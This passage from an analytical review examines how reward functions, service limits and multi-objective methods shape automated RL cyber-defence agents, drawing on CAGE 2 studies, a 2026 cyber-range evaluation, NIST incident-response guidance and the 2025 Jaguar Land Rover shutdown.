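The limits cut restores by 96%, but the defender then scored 200 points worse than one that did nothing. Silva argues that giving up some security is necessary because an organisation could not deploy a defender that breaks its limits in every episode. That argument would justify a somewhat lower score, but this defender provided no net protection. Doing nothing also meets all three limits and needs no training.

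The added features made the score even worse. The average of 48.2 restores was within the limit, but one episode in seven exceeded it. The block takes effect only after the limit is used up, so several defenders acting at once can overshoot it. Silva also tried a model that predicts breaches up to 100 steps ahead. In a single run of 100 episodes, it reduced breaches of the restore limit to 5% of episodes, but the defenders broke the limit on firewall changes in 31%.

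### Why the limits worked so poorly

All of Silva's defenders had very little training. The main runs lasted 200 episodes, whereas Rice and colleagues trained KEEP for up to 10,000. Doing nothing scored nearly the same in their audit as in Silva's runs, so the scores are comparable. Yet in the audit H-MARL, with no limit on restores, lost only 136 points per episode and ordered 37 restores. Silva's finding that every defender trained without limits broke the restore limit in every episode therefore applies only to defenders with little training.

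The restore counts also seem to include orders that the simulator dropped. In a zone of average size, roughly one valid order in six is a restore. Five random defenders that each sent an order at every step would order about 430 restores per episode, close to the 426 that Silva reports. If they waited for each action to finish, they would order about 180. The 355 restores in the table are therefore probably a poor measure of how often hosts were interrupted.

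The results also cannot show that the multiplier worked, because Silva leaves separate tests of the multipliers and the hard block to future work. If the hard block operated throughout training, five defenders could exceed the limit of 50 by at most four restores, so a single correction could raise the multiplier by at most 0.04. At the average of 15.5 restores, the rule would push the multiplier towards zero. The block on restores without a visible alert, which begins after ten of them, is a more likely reason for the low count.

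The limit on firewall changes may have lowered the score. Opening a connection counts toward the limit, just as closing one does. A defender that had used its 20 changes could not reopen the connections it had closed, and their users would keep failing for the rest of the episode. By the earlier estimate, blocking one busy connection in Phase 1 loses about 4.2 points per step, so one such block lasting 48 steps would account for the 200-point shortfall. Silva did not test this explanation. Limiting the total time that connections stay closed would at least not discourage the defender from reopening them.

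### Three policies on a Pareto front

A multi-objective design replaces the single reward with a vector, a list with one number for each objective. If the attacker holds two of the firm's hosts and one host is offline, the defender receives (−2, −1) for that step. Over an episode, reluctant restoring earns (−60, −20), selective restoring (−45, −60) and constant restoring (−20, −100).

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, so they form a Pareto front, the set of policies where doing better on one objective means doing worse on another. A policy with (−50, −70) would not be on the front, because selective restoring is better on both objectives.

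A weighted sum can miss some policies on the Pareto front. If a host-step of compromise counts twice as much as a host-step offline, the total loss is 140 for both reluctant and constant restoring, and 150 for selective restoring. No other weights make selective restoring the best policy either, although a manager might well prefer it to the two extremes.

The Chebyshev method can find such trade-offs. It compares each policy with an ideal point that combines the best value for each objective, here 20 host-steps held and 20 offline, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With the same double weight on host compromise, the largest shortfalls are 80 for reluctant restoring, 50 for selective and 80 for constant, so the method picks selective restoring.

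### Separate scores for security and users' access

O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, applied these ideas to CAGE 2. They increased the number of user hosts from five to nine and enterprise servers from three to six, lengthened episodes to 512 steps, and used Meander as the attacker.

Their security objective is the usual CAGE 2 reward, including the 1-point penalty for restoring a machine. The access objective, which they call "sign of life", counts the ports (connection points for services) that a simulated user can reach on a randomly chosen machine. The defender can start extra services, which open more ports. Restoring a machine closes those extra ports and incurs the penalty, so it lowers both scores.

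The access score may not measure useful service well. In the standard CAGE 2 gym, the only services a defender can start are decoys. Unless the team added real services, a defender could raise its access score by filling the network with decoys that no user needs.

The team compared two algorithms. Multi-objective PPO (MOPPO) estimates the advantage of an action separately for each objective, then combines the estimates using weights the designer supplies. Each training run produces one policy for one set of weights. A Pareto-conditioned network (PCN) is a single network that takes a target score for each objective as input, so an operator could, in principle, change priorities without retraining.

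### Results against a single-objective defender

O'Driscoll and colleagues split the CAGE 2 reward into two parts, one for the attacker's access to hosts and one for the losses from disruption and restores. In their comparison of MOPPO with an ordinary PPO defender, which did not use the access score, they gave both parts equal weight, so the two defenders pursued essentially the same total. Over ten training runs, MOPPO learned about 30% faster and finished with a reward about 17% higher than PPO.

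The team suggests that one part may have been much easier to learn than the other. Whatever the reason, the improvement is in training and is not evidence of a better balance between security and service.

The team used the access score when training 11 MOPPO policies, changing the weights in steps of 0.1. The table gives the average scores for six of them.

| Weight on users' access | Security score | Access score |
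|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.4 | −781 | 3,218 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 |
| 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 improved access by half and lowered the security score by only 54 points. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 improved access by 49 points but lowered the security score by 1,846. These trade-offs could not be predicted from the weights alone, which is a good reason to measure the Pareto front before choosing a policy.

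The policy with a weight of 0.6 roughly doubles access compared with the policy trained on security alone, but it also raises the security loss by 69%. O'Driscoll and colleagues single it out for greatly improving access with "minimal impact" on the attacker's progress. Some owners would accept that trade-off, but few would call a 69% increase in security loss minimal.

Two of the 11 policies were not on the front. The policy with a weight of 0.4, for example, did worse than the one with 0.3 on both scores. Noise or incomplete training probably explains this, since each weight had only one policy. Chebyshev weighting produced some slightly better policies, but more of its policies clustered near the extremes.

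The PCN performed much worse. The team trained it for 10 million steps, compared with 750,000 for each MOPPO policy, and then set the scores of each of the 11 policies as its target. Its results were usually similar whatever the target, and they varied widely between episodes. Such networks learn from the scores of past episodes and cannot distinguish the effects of good decisions from those of luck, which is a serious weakness when both the attacker and the users behave randomly.

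### Changing priorities after training

With a set of MOPPO policies, an operator can change priorities by switching policies. O'Driscoll and colleagues did this halfway through an episode, at step 256, and the balance between security and access changed accordingly. A hospital might use a security-heavy policy at night and one that favours access during the day.

This flexibility requires more training. Each policy took about four hours, so 11 took about 44, roughly the same as the 48 hours for the PCN. With three objectives, varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 66 combinations, which would take 11 days to train on the same machine. Four objectives give 286 combinations and would take almost seven weeks.

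A service limit needs only one defender, but that defender usually has to be retrained when the limit changes. Silva's most elaborate defender receives its remaining allowances as input, but only as fractions of each limit. Half of a 50-restore allowance and half of a 20-restore allowance are therefore the same input, so an operator could not simply enter a stricter limit and expect the defender to adapt. Silva recommends that each organisation choose its own limits and repeat the evaluation.

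*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) lets the defending organisation state its priorities more directly. It proposes a resilience measure that accounts for how much the organisation values confidentiality, integrity and availability, and how critical each resource is. The paper tests the measure on a simulated workflow in CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, and uses it to develop defenders that combine preventive action with prompt recovery.

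### The judgements that remain

Managers can debate a limit such as "no more than four machines offline at once" more easily than a penalty of 1 point per restore, because the terms are familiar, and anyone with the logs can check whether the defender complied. But somebody still has to decide what the limit should count. CyberBattleSim's limit applies at each moment and would allow 40% of the network to stay offline indefinitely. Silva's limit applies to a whole episode and would allow a defender to use all 50 restores in the busiest hour. It also treats a spare laptop the same as a server in the middle of a military mission.

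A Pareto front shows the trade-offs between policies and leaves the choice to the owner. The owner can also apply a limit to the front after training. If the access score must be at least 4,500, the best security score among the 11 MOPPO policies comes from the one with a weight of 0.6. Lowering the minimum to 3,500 would allow the policy with a weight of 0.3, whose security score is 419 points better. The owner can then decide whether the extra access is worth 419 points of security.

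To answer, the owner needs to know what the 419 points represent, which can't be read from the security score because it is still the CAGE 2 weighted sum. The difference could come from about 42 steps of disruption on the operational server or from 419 additional restores, which would not be equivalent for a factory. Scoring disruption, compromised hosts and restores separately would distinguish these cases, but it would require training policies for four objectives instead of two.

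## A 2026 cyber range test: host values set by an outside party

Simulator designers usually choose the penalties themselves. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) took the value of each host from people outside their team. They trained defenders in a simulator, then tested them on a cyber range, a network of working virtual machines built for security exercises. Their best defender beat a simple rule, but against one of the two attackers it did worse than a defender that did nothing.

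### The range, the attacker and the defenders

The range runs on Crate, a platform that the Swedish Defence Research Agency built and maintains. The test network, ADS-24, has 37 virtual machines in four subnets and handles maintenance records, spare parts and salaries. Simulated users on the client machines exchange emails, open files and visit internal web pages. One subnet contains the monitoring systems and is off limits to both sides.

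The attacker is Lore, a program that chooses and carries out attack techniques automatically. In its Guided setting, it ignores machines that are not on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its Exploratory setting, it picks targets more randomly and has more techniques. It starts on a log server that the defender can neither see nor act on. The team had meant to monitor that server too, but did not notice during the tests that a piece of software was missing.

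An episode lasts two hours. Every 30 seconds, the team's software collects new alerts from Wazuh, a security monitoring system, and matches them to steps in a model of possible attacks. If anything has changed, the defender chooses one action. It can wait, shut a host down, or restrict it, which blocks the host's traffic to and from other subnets. It cannot clean a host or switch it back on, so every shutdown lasts until the end of the episode.

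The team compared four automated defenders. The first does nothing, and the second is an alert rule that shuts down or restricts whatever an alert points to. The team trained the other two with PPO in the simulator, one on perfect alerts and one on noisy alerts. The noisy alerts falsely reported 1% of the possible attack steps at each time step and omitted 1% of the real ones. Five people with log analysis experience also did the task, using a dashboard and a simple web form.

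### Three ratings for each host

Staff at the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration, who created the original scenario, rated each class of host from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost of one step is

cost(t) = Σ (Cᵢ + Iᵢ) + Σ Aⱼ + ½·Σ Aₖ

where i runs over the hosts whose data the attacker has read and changed, j over the hosts the defender has shut down, and k over those it has restricted. In the simulator, reading and changing data are separate attack steps. On the range, Lore has no action for either, so the team counted both from the moment it could run commands with elevated rights.

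The first sum is an ordinary penalty for compromised hosts. The other two are penalties for the defender's actions, repeated at every step. They don't measure downtime, so the defender receives no availability penalty if the attacker takes a host down.

### When to shut down the payroll server

The payroll server has ratings of 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability. The penalty per step is therefore 7 points for a compromise, 5 for a shutdown and 2.5 for a restriction. The table gives the expected penalty per step for each choice when the attacker is about to try to compromise the server, assuming that a shutdown always keeps the attacker out.

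| Chance of compromise if left alone | Chance if restricted | Wait | Restrict | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | **1.4** | 2.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 10% | 4.2 | **3.2** | 5 |
| 90% | 60% | 6.3 | 6.7 | **5** |

Restricting beats waiting if it lowers the chance of compromise by more than 36 percentage points. Shutting down beats waiting if the chance of compromise exceeds 71%. Shutting down beats restricting only if the attacker would have more than a 36% chance of getting in even with the restriction, for example from another machine in the same subnet.

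The thresholds vary a good deal between hosts. Shutting down a web server (1, 4 and 2) is expected to lose less value than waiting once the chance of compromise exceeds 40%. For the file server (2, 2 and 4), a shutdown loses as much value as a certain compromise, so it is worthwhile only if it protects other hosts.

The timing of a shutdown also affects the score. A defender that shuts down the payroll server for a whole 240-step episode loses 1,200 points. If the attacker were certain to take the server halfway through, the defender would lose 840 points by doing nothing and 600 by shutting it down just before the attack.

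Once the attacker has the data, the defender gains nothing on that host by acting. In the simulator, a completed attack step stays completed, and the scoring on the range appears to work the same way. The defender then loses 7 points per step by waiting, 9.5 by restricting the host and 12 by shutting it down. Acting is worthwhile only if it stops the attacker from moving on, and a shutdown has to save at least 5 points per step elsewhere.

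### In the simulator, false alerts shut down most of the network

Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, describe the training and the first tests. The simulated attackers searched the network at random or in a fixed order. These are the average losses per episode on a model of the full network:

| Defender | No false or missed alerts | 1% false and missed alerts |
|---|---|---|
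| Does nothing | 81,009 | 81,336 |
| Alert rule | 6,147 | 61,653 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | 6,501 | 62,453 |
| Trained on noisy alerts | 9,614 | 60,355 |

With perfect alerts, the alert rule did best by disabling the attacker's first host almost at once, so there was no reason to train a defender. The training networks had about 260 observable attack steps, so a 1% error rate produced roughly three false alerts at every time step. These errors raised the losses of the alert rule and the defender trained on perfect alerts about tenfold.

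The size of those losses suggests that all three active defenders disabled most of the network, whatever the attacker did. The 29 hosts with published ratings have a total availability of 133, so shutting them all down for 500 steps, the minimum length of these tests, loses 66,500 points. The three defenders' losses were within about a tenth of that figure and varied little between episodes. This inference assumes that most episodes ended near the minimum length. Training on noisy alerts improved on the rule by only 2%.

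The team also trained an attacker in the same simulator. This attacker tended to exploit software vulnerabilities, which was a quicker route with fewer visible steps, and every defender did much worse against it.

### On the range, waiting was often better

The range tests covered 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. The table shows the average losses with simulated users present, split into losses from compromises and losses from the defender's own actions.

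| Defender | Guided: compromises | Guided: defence | Guided: total | Exploratory: compromises | Exploratory: defence | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Alert rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Trained on noisy alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
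| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Only the defender trained on noisy alerts was more efficient overall than the rule, although the abstract describes the trained defenders in general that way. The other trained defender lost more than the rule against both attackers, with and without users.

Against the Exploratory attacker, the defender trained on noisy alerts also beat doing nothing, but its results varied widely. Its lead of 2,278 points is only about 1.4 standard errors if its episodes were spread evenly over the four combinations of attacker and users. It had a similar lead in the episodes without users, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

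Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing was the best automated policy, and only one of the three people who faced that attacker scored better. This is partly because the episode was short. The team chose two hours because Lore needed about that long to reach its goals on an undefended network, so scoring stops at about the time Lore takes the payroll server. If Lore took the server ten minutes before the end, the defender would lose 140 points for it, and the score would leave out the later consequences that a real company would face.

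In the simulator, doing nothing had ranked last in every test. The simulator's attackers kept going until they had most of the network, whereas the Guided attacker took few valuable machines. A defender that has learned to expect the simulator's attackers will overreact to the Guided one.

### The cost of false alarms

Nyberg and colleagues did not count needless actions, but their runs against the Guided attacker give an estimate of how much those actions added to the defence cost. The simulated users attack nothing, so the extra defence cost when they are present comes almost entirely from false alarms. This extra was 2,616 points for the defender trained on noisy alerts, 4,256 for the alert rule and 6,279 for the defender trained on perfect alerts. Shutting down one client machine for the whole two-hour episode adds 1,200 points, so these amounts are equivalent to shutting down about two,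 three and a half, and five machines for that long.

The defenders waited in 94%, 88% and 85% of decisions, in the same order. But they could not reverse any action, so one mistaken shutdown in the first minute did as much harm as 120 mistaken shutdowns in the last minute.

False alarms also gave the attacker time, because the defender can take only one action per step and Lore could continue its attack while the defender handled harmless alerts. With users present, the cost of compromises by the Guided attacker rose by 59% for the rule and by 76% for the defender trained on perfect alerts.

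The real alert error rate was higher than the one used in training. The team estimated that each attack step appeared falsely 1.7% of the time without users and 3.3% with them, and the errors were concentrated on certain hosts and steps. The people did far better. Against the Guided attacker, their defence cost equalled that of shutting down one client machine for about 80 minutes. Only five people took part, for one episode each, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in defence costs is large.

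The team also counted a response from the moment the defender sent the order, although some orders failed, for instance because a queue was full. As in CAGE 4, a defender could therefore lose points for an action that never happened. An early version of the restriction also cut the host off from the monitoring subnet, so the defender could not see anything on it, and the formula has no cost for lost visibility.

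### Adding up ratings from 1 to 5

The ratings are ordinal, so a host rated 4 matters more than one rated 3, but the scale doesn't show how much more. Adding the ratings assumes that the gaps between them are all equal and that one point of confidentiality is worth one point of availability.

Replacing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps the hosts in the same order on each scale. The new values would represent the views of a rater who meant each level to be twice as serious as the one below just as faithfully. With those values, the threshold for shutting down the payroll server rises from 71% to 89%, and the threshold for the web server falls from 40% to 22%. The defender should therefore behave differently on both hosts, even though their ranking hasn't changed.

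The sum also leaves out dependence between hosts. Each of the 16 client machines has the same three ratings as the domain controller, the server that manages logins for the Windows machines. Shutting down the controller therefore counts the same as shutting down one employee's computer, even if it leaves everybody unable to log in.

The balance between security and availability matters at least as much as the individual ratings. Nyberg and colleagues recalculated the results with different weights and concluded that, against the Guided attacker, the penalty for compromises would have to be roughly 30% higher before any defender was worth using. The published averages support this for episodes without users, where the penalty would have to be 25% higher for the defender trained on noisy alerts. With users, it would have to be about 3.4 times as high. None of the defenders trained with these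 other weights, so a retrained one might be worth using at a lower penalty.

### Half the cost for a restriction

The simulator paper's reason for the factor of one half is that people can still work with a restricted host from inside its own subnet. This is plausible for a client machine, whose user can still use local files but loses email and shared folders.

It is much less convincing for servers. All the simulated users with their own machines are in the client subnet, and the payroll server is in another. Restricting the server cuts off all of these users, so for them it is no better than a shutdown. Other servers in the payroll server's subnet may still need it, so the right factor is perhaps somewhat below 1. At a factor of 1, restricting the payroll server would lose the defender the full 5 points per step and protect the server less well than a shutdown, so the defender should never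 restrict it.

A designer could replace the fixed factor with the share of a host's normal connections that cross the subnet boundary, calculated from ordinary traffic logs. The factor would then differ between hosts, and the owner could check it.

### Costs that grow with every step

The cost function adds the same amount for each step that passes. This is a reasonable start for modelling a shutdown. Except on the day before salaries are due, an hour without the payroll server is probably about twice as bad as half an hour.

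A penalty per step makes less sense for stolen data. If the attacker reads the payroll files in the first minute, the defender loses 2 points per step for confidentiality, or about 480 by the end. If the attacker reads them in the last minute, the defender loses 4 points at most, although the harm to the employees whose salaries leaked is nearly the same. A single large penalty at the moment of theft would fit better. A penalty per step suits altered data, which can cause new errors until someone corrects it.

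### Official guidance on containment

In April 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its guidance on handling security incidents as SP 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guidance divides response decisions among several people and gives no numerical values or formula for making them. Leadership may have authority over high-impact responses, such as shutting down critical services. The owners of systems and business processes may have useful knowledge about which ones to protect and recover first. A written policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment.

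They suggest setting priorities using factors such as how critical the asset is, the effect on operations and data, how far the attack has progressed, and how easily the organisation can recover. They also recommend considering the disruption that recovery causes, and weighing operational, safety, privacy and reputational risks alongside security.

For containment, they also consider how long the measure is meant to last. Their examples are an emergency workaround to remove within hours, a temporary one to remove within two weeks, and a permanent solution. The defenders in the range test could not choose a duration. If they could have shut a host down for ten minutes and then looked again, false alarms would have done far less harm.

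Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, such as moving an infected machine to an isolated network, but recommend always letting staff choose actions by hand, instead of or in addition to the automated ones. This advice is sensible given the results on the range.

By this standard, Nyberg and colleagues were right to take the ratings from outside. A team that sets the values and also trains the defenders could unintentionally choose values that make its method look better. But the researchers themselves decided to add the ratings, to halve the penalty for a restriction and to apply a penalty at every step, and those choices determine the thresholds as much as the ratings do. It would be better for business owners to estimate the cost of an outage by length and time of day, for security staff to estimate the chance and consequences of a compromise, and for leadership to approve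 how the two are weighed against each other. The designers would then show all three groups worked examples like the payroll table and ask whether they agree with the resulting decisions.

### Jaguar Land Rover shuts down its own systems

On 2 September 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) announced that it had responded to an attack by "proactively shutting down our systems" (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). It reported severe disruption to production and sales, and no evidence at that stage of stolen customer data. In its November results, JLR (2025) said its first step was to shut down all its global systems. Manufacturing restarted in phases from 8 October.

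The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which classifies British cyber incidents by their financial impact, estimated the total loss to the UK at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) across more than 5,000 organisations. It put JLR's loss at £108 million per week without production. Five weeks at that rate come to £540 million, less than a third of the total. Most of the rest came from the slow restart, the rebuilding of IT systems, and losses at suppliers and dealers.

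The estimate may be somewhat high. The Centre assumed that output would recover in a straight line until early January 2026, but production was back to normal by mid-November. On the Centre's assumptions, the faster recovery would reduce JLR's part of the loss by roughly £400 million, before allowing for cars it would have made up later.

JLR recorded £196 million of exceptional costs for the incident in the quarter to September. It also lost £485 million before tax and exceptional items, a loss to which the incident, US tariffs and the end of old Jaguar models all contributed. In the next quarter, it lost another £310 million on the same measure, partly because cars took time to reach buyers around the world after production had recovered (JLR, 2026).

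Each of these figures combines the harm from the attack with the harm from the shutdown, and nobody can observe what the attackers would have done if the systems had stayed on.

### Two reasonable views of the shutdown

JLR's security staff had good reasons to stop everything. The Cyber Monitoring Centre infers from the decision that there was at least a significant risk of attackers reaching the systems that run the factories. An uncontrolled stop of those systems could have done further damage. In the first hours of an attack, a company rarely knows which machines are safe, so a partial shutdown might leave the attacker on the ones still running. Although costly, a shutdown can also be reversed, unlike data theft.

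The ADS-24 ratings deduct 133 points per step for shutting down all 29 hosts and 197 for losing them all to the attacker. As a rough guide, if those were the only possible losses, a total shutdown would be the better choice once the chance of a total compromise exceeded 68%. A security team that feared damage to factory machinery would shut down at a much lower probability.

A business owner could fairly reply that a stopped factory has a certain cost, while the attacker's next move is uncertain, and would also ask whether some systems could have stayed on or come back sooner. Suppliers suffered severe cash-flow problems, and some cut pay or laid off staff. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) of 25 September reported progress on processing suppliers' invoices and on the centre that distributes spare parts. Both were recovering about two weeks before manufacturing restarted. The order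 may partly reflect what was easiest to rebuild, but JLR's chief executive said that the company had prioritised the systems of clients, retailers and suppliers. Someone rating hosts at a carmaker might well have given the invoicing server a 3.

### Which of these costs a reward could include

Lost production is the easiest to represent. At £108 million a week, a halt costs about £5,400 per 30-second step. A designer could use that as the downtime cost of the production systems, much as CAGE 4 assigns higher penalties to zones with an active mission. However, pricing one rating also prices the others. If an availability rating of 5 is worth £5,400 per step, a confidentiality rating of 2 is worth about £2,100 per step, or £510,000 over two hours, and the owner would have to decide whether that is close to the cost of a data leak.

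A gym could also represent the slow restart by restoring a host's output gradually, rather than all at once, and continuing to deduct points until the recovery is complete. That would make short, early interruptions more attractive than long ones, which a flat penalty per step does not.

Harm to suppliers is harder to represent in a reward. A supplier with three weeks of cash loses little in the first two weeks but may fail in the fourth, so the reward would need to track its reserves. The designer would also have to decide whether to count losses at other companies at all. JLR evidently thought they counted, since it set up a £500 million scheme to pay qualifying suppliers early, but a reward based on JLR's own accounts would include only part of the harm. The same question is more acute for lost wages and the strain on laid-off workers, and it can't be answered by measuring the network.

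Discounting also limits how well the reward can reflect long shutdowns. With the discount factor of 0.99 used to train these defenders and 30-second steps, a five-hour shutdown counts for 99.8% as much as a five-week one. Representing a case like JLR's would require much longer steps or a separate estimate of the losses that continue after the episode ends.

A gym can run the same attack many times, with and without the shutdown, and measure the difference, which nobody can observe at JLR. The measurement would be only as accurate as the simulated attacker. On ADS-24, changing from the simulator's attackers to Lore's Guided setting turned doing nothing from the worst policy into the best automated one.
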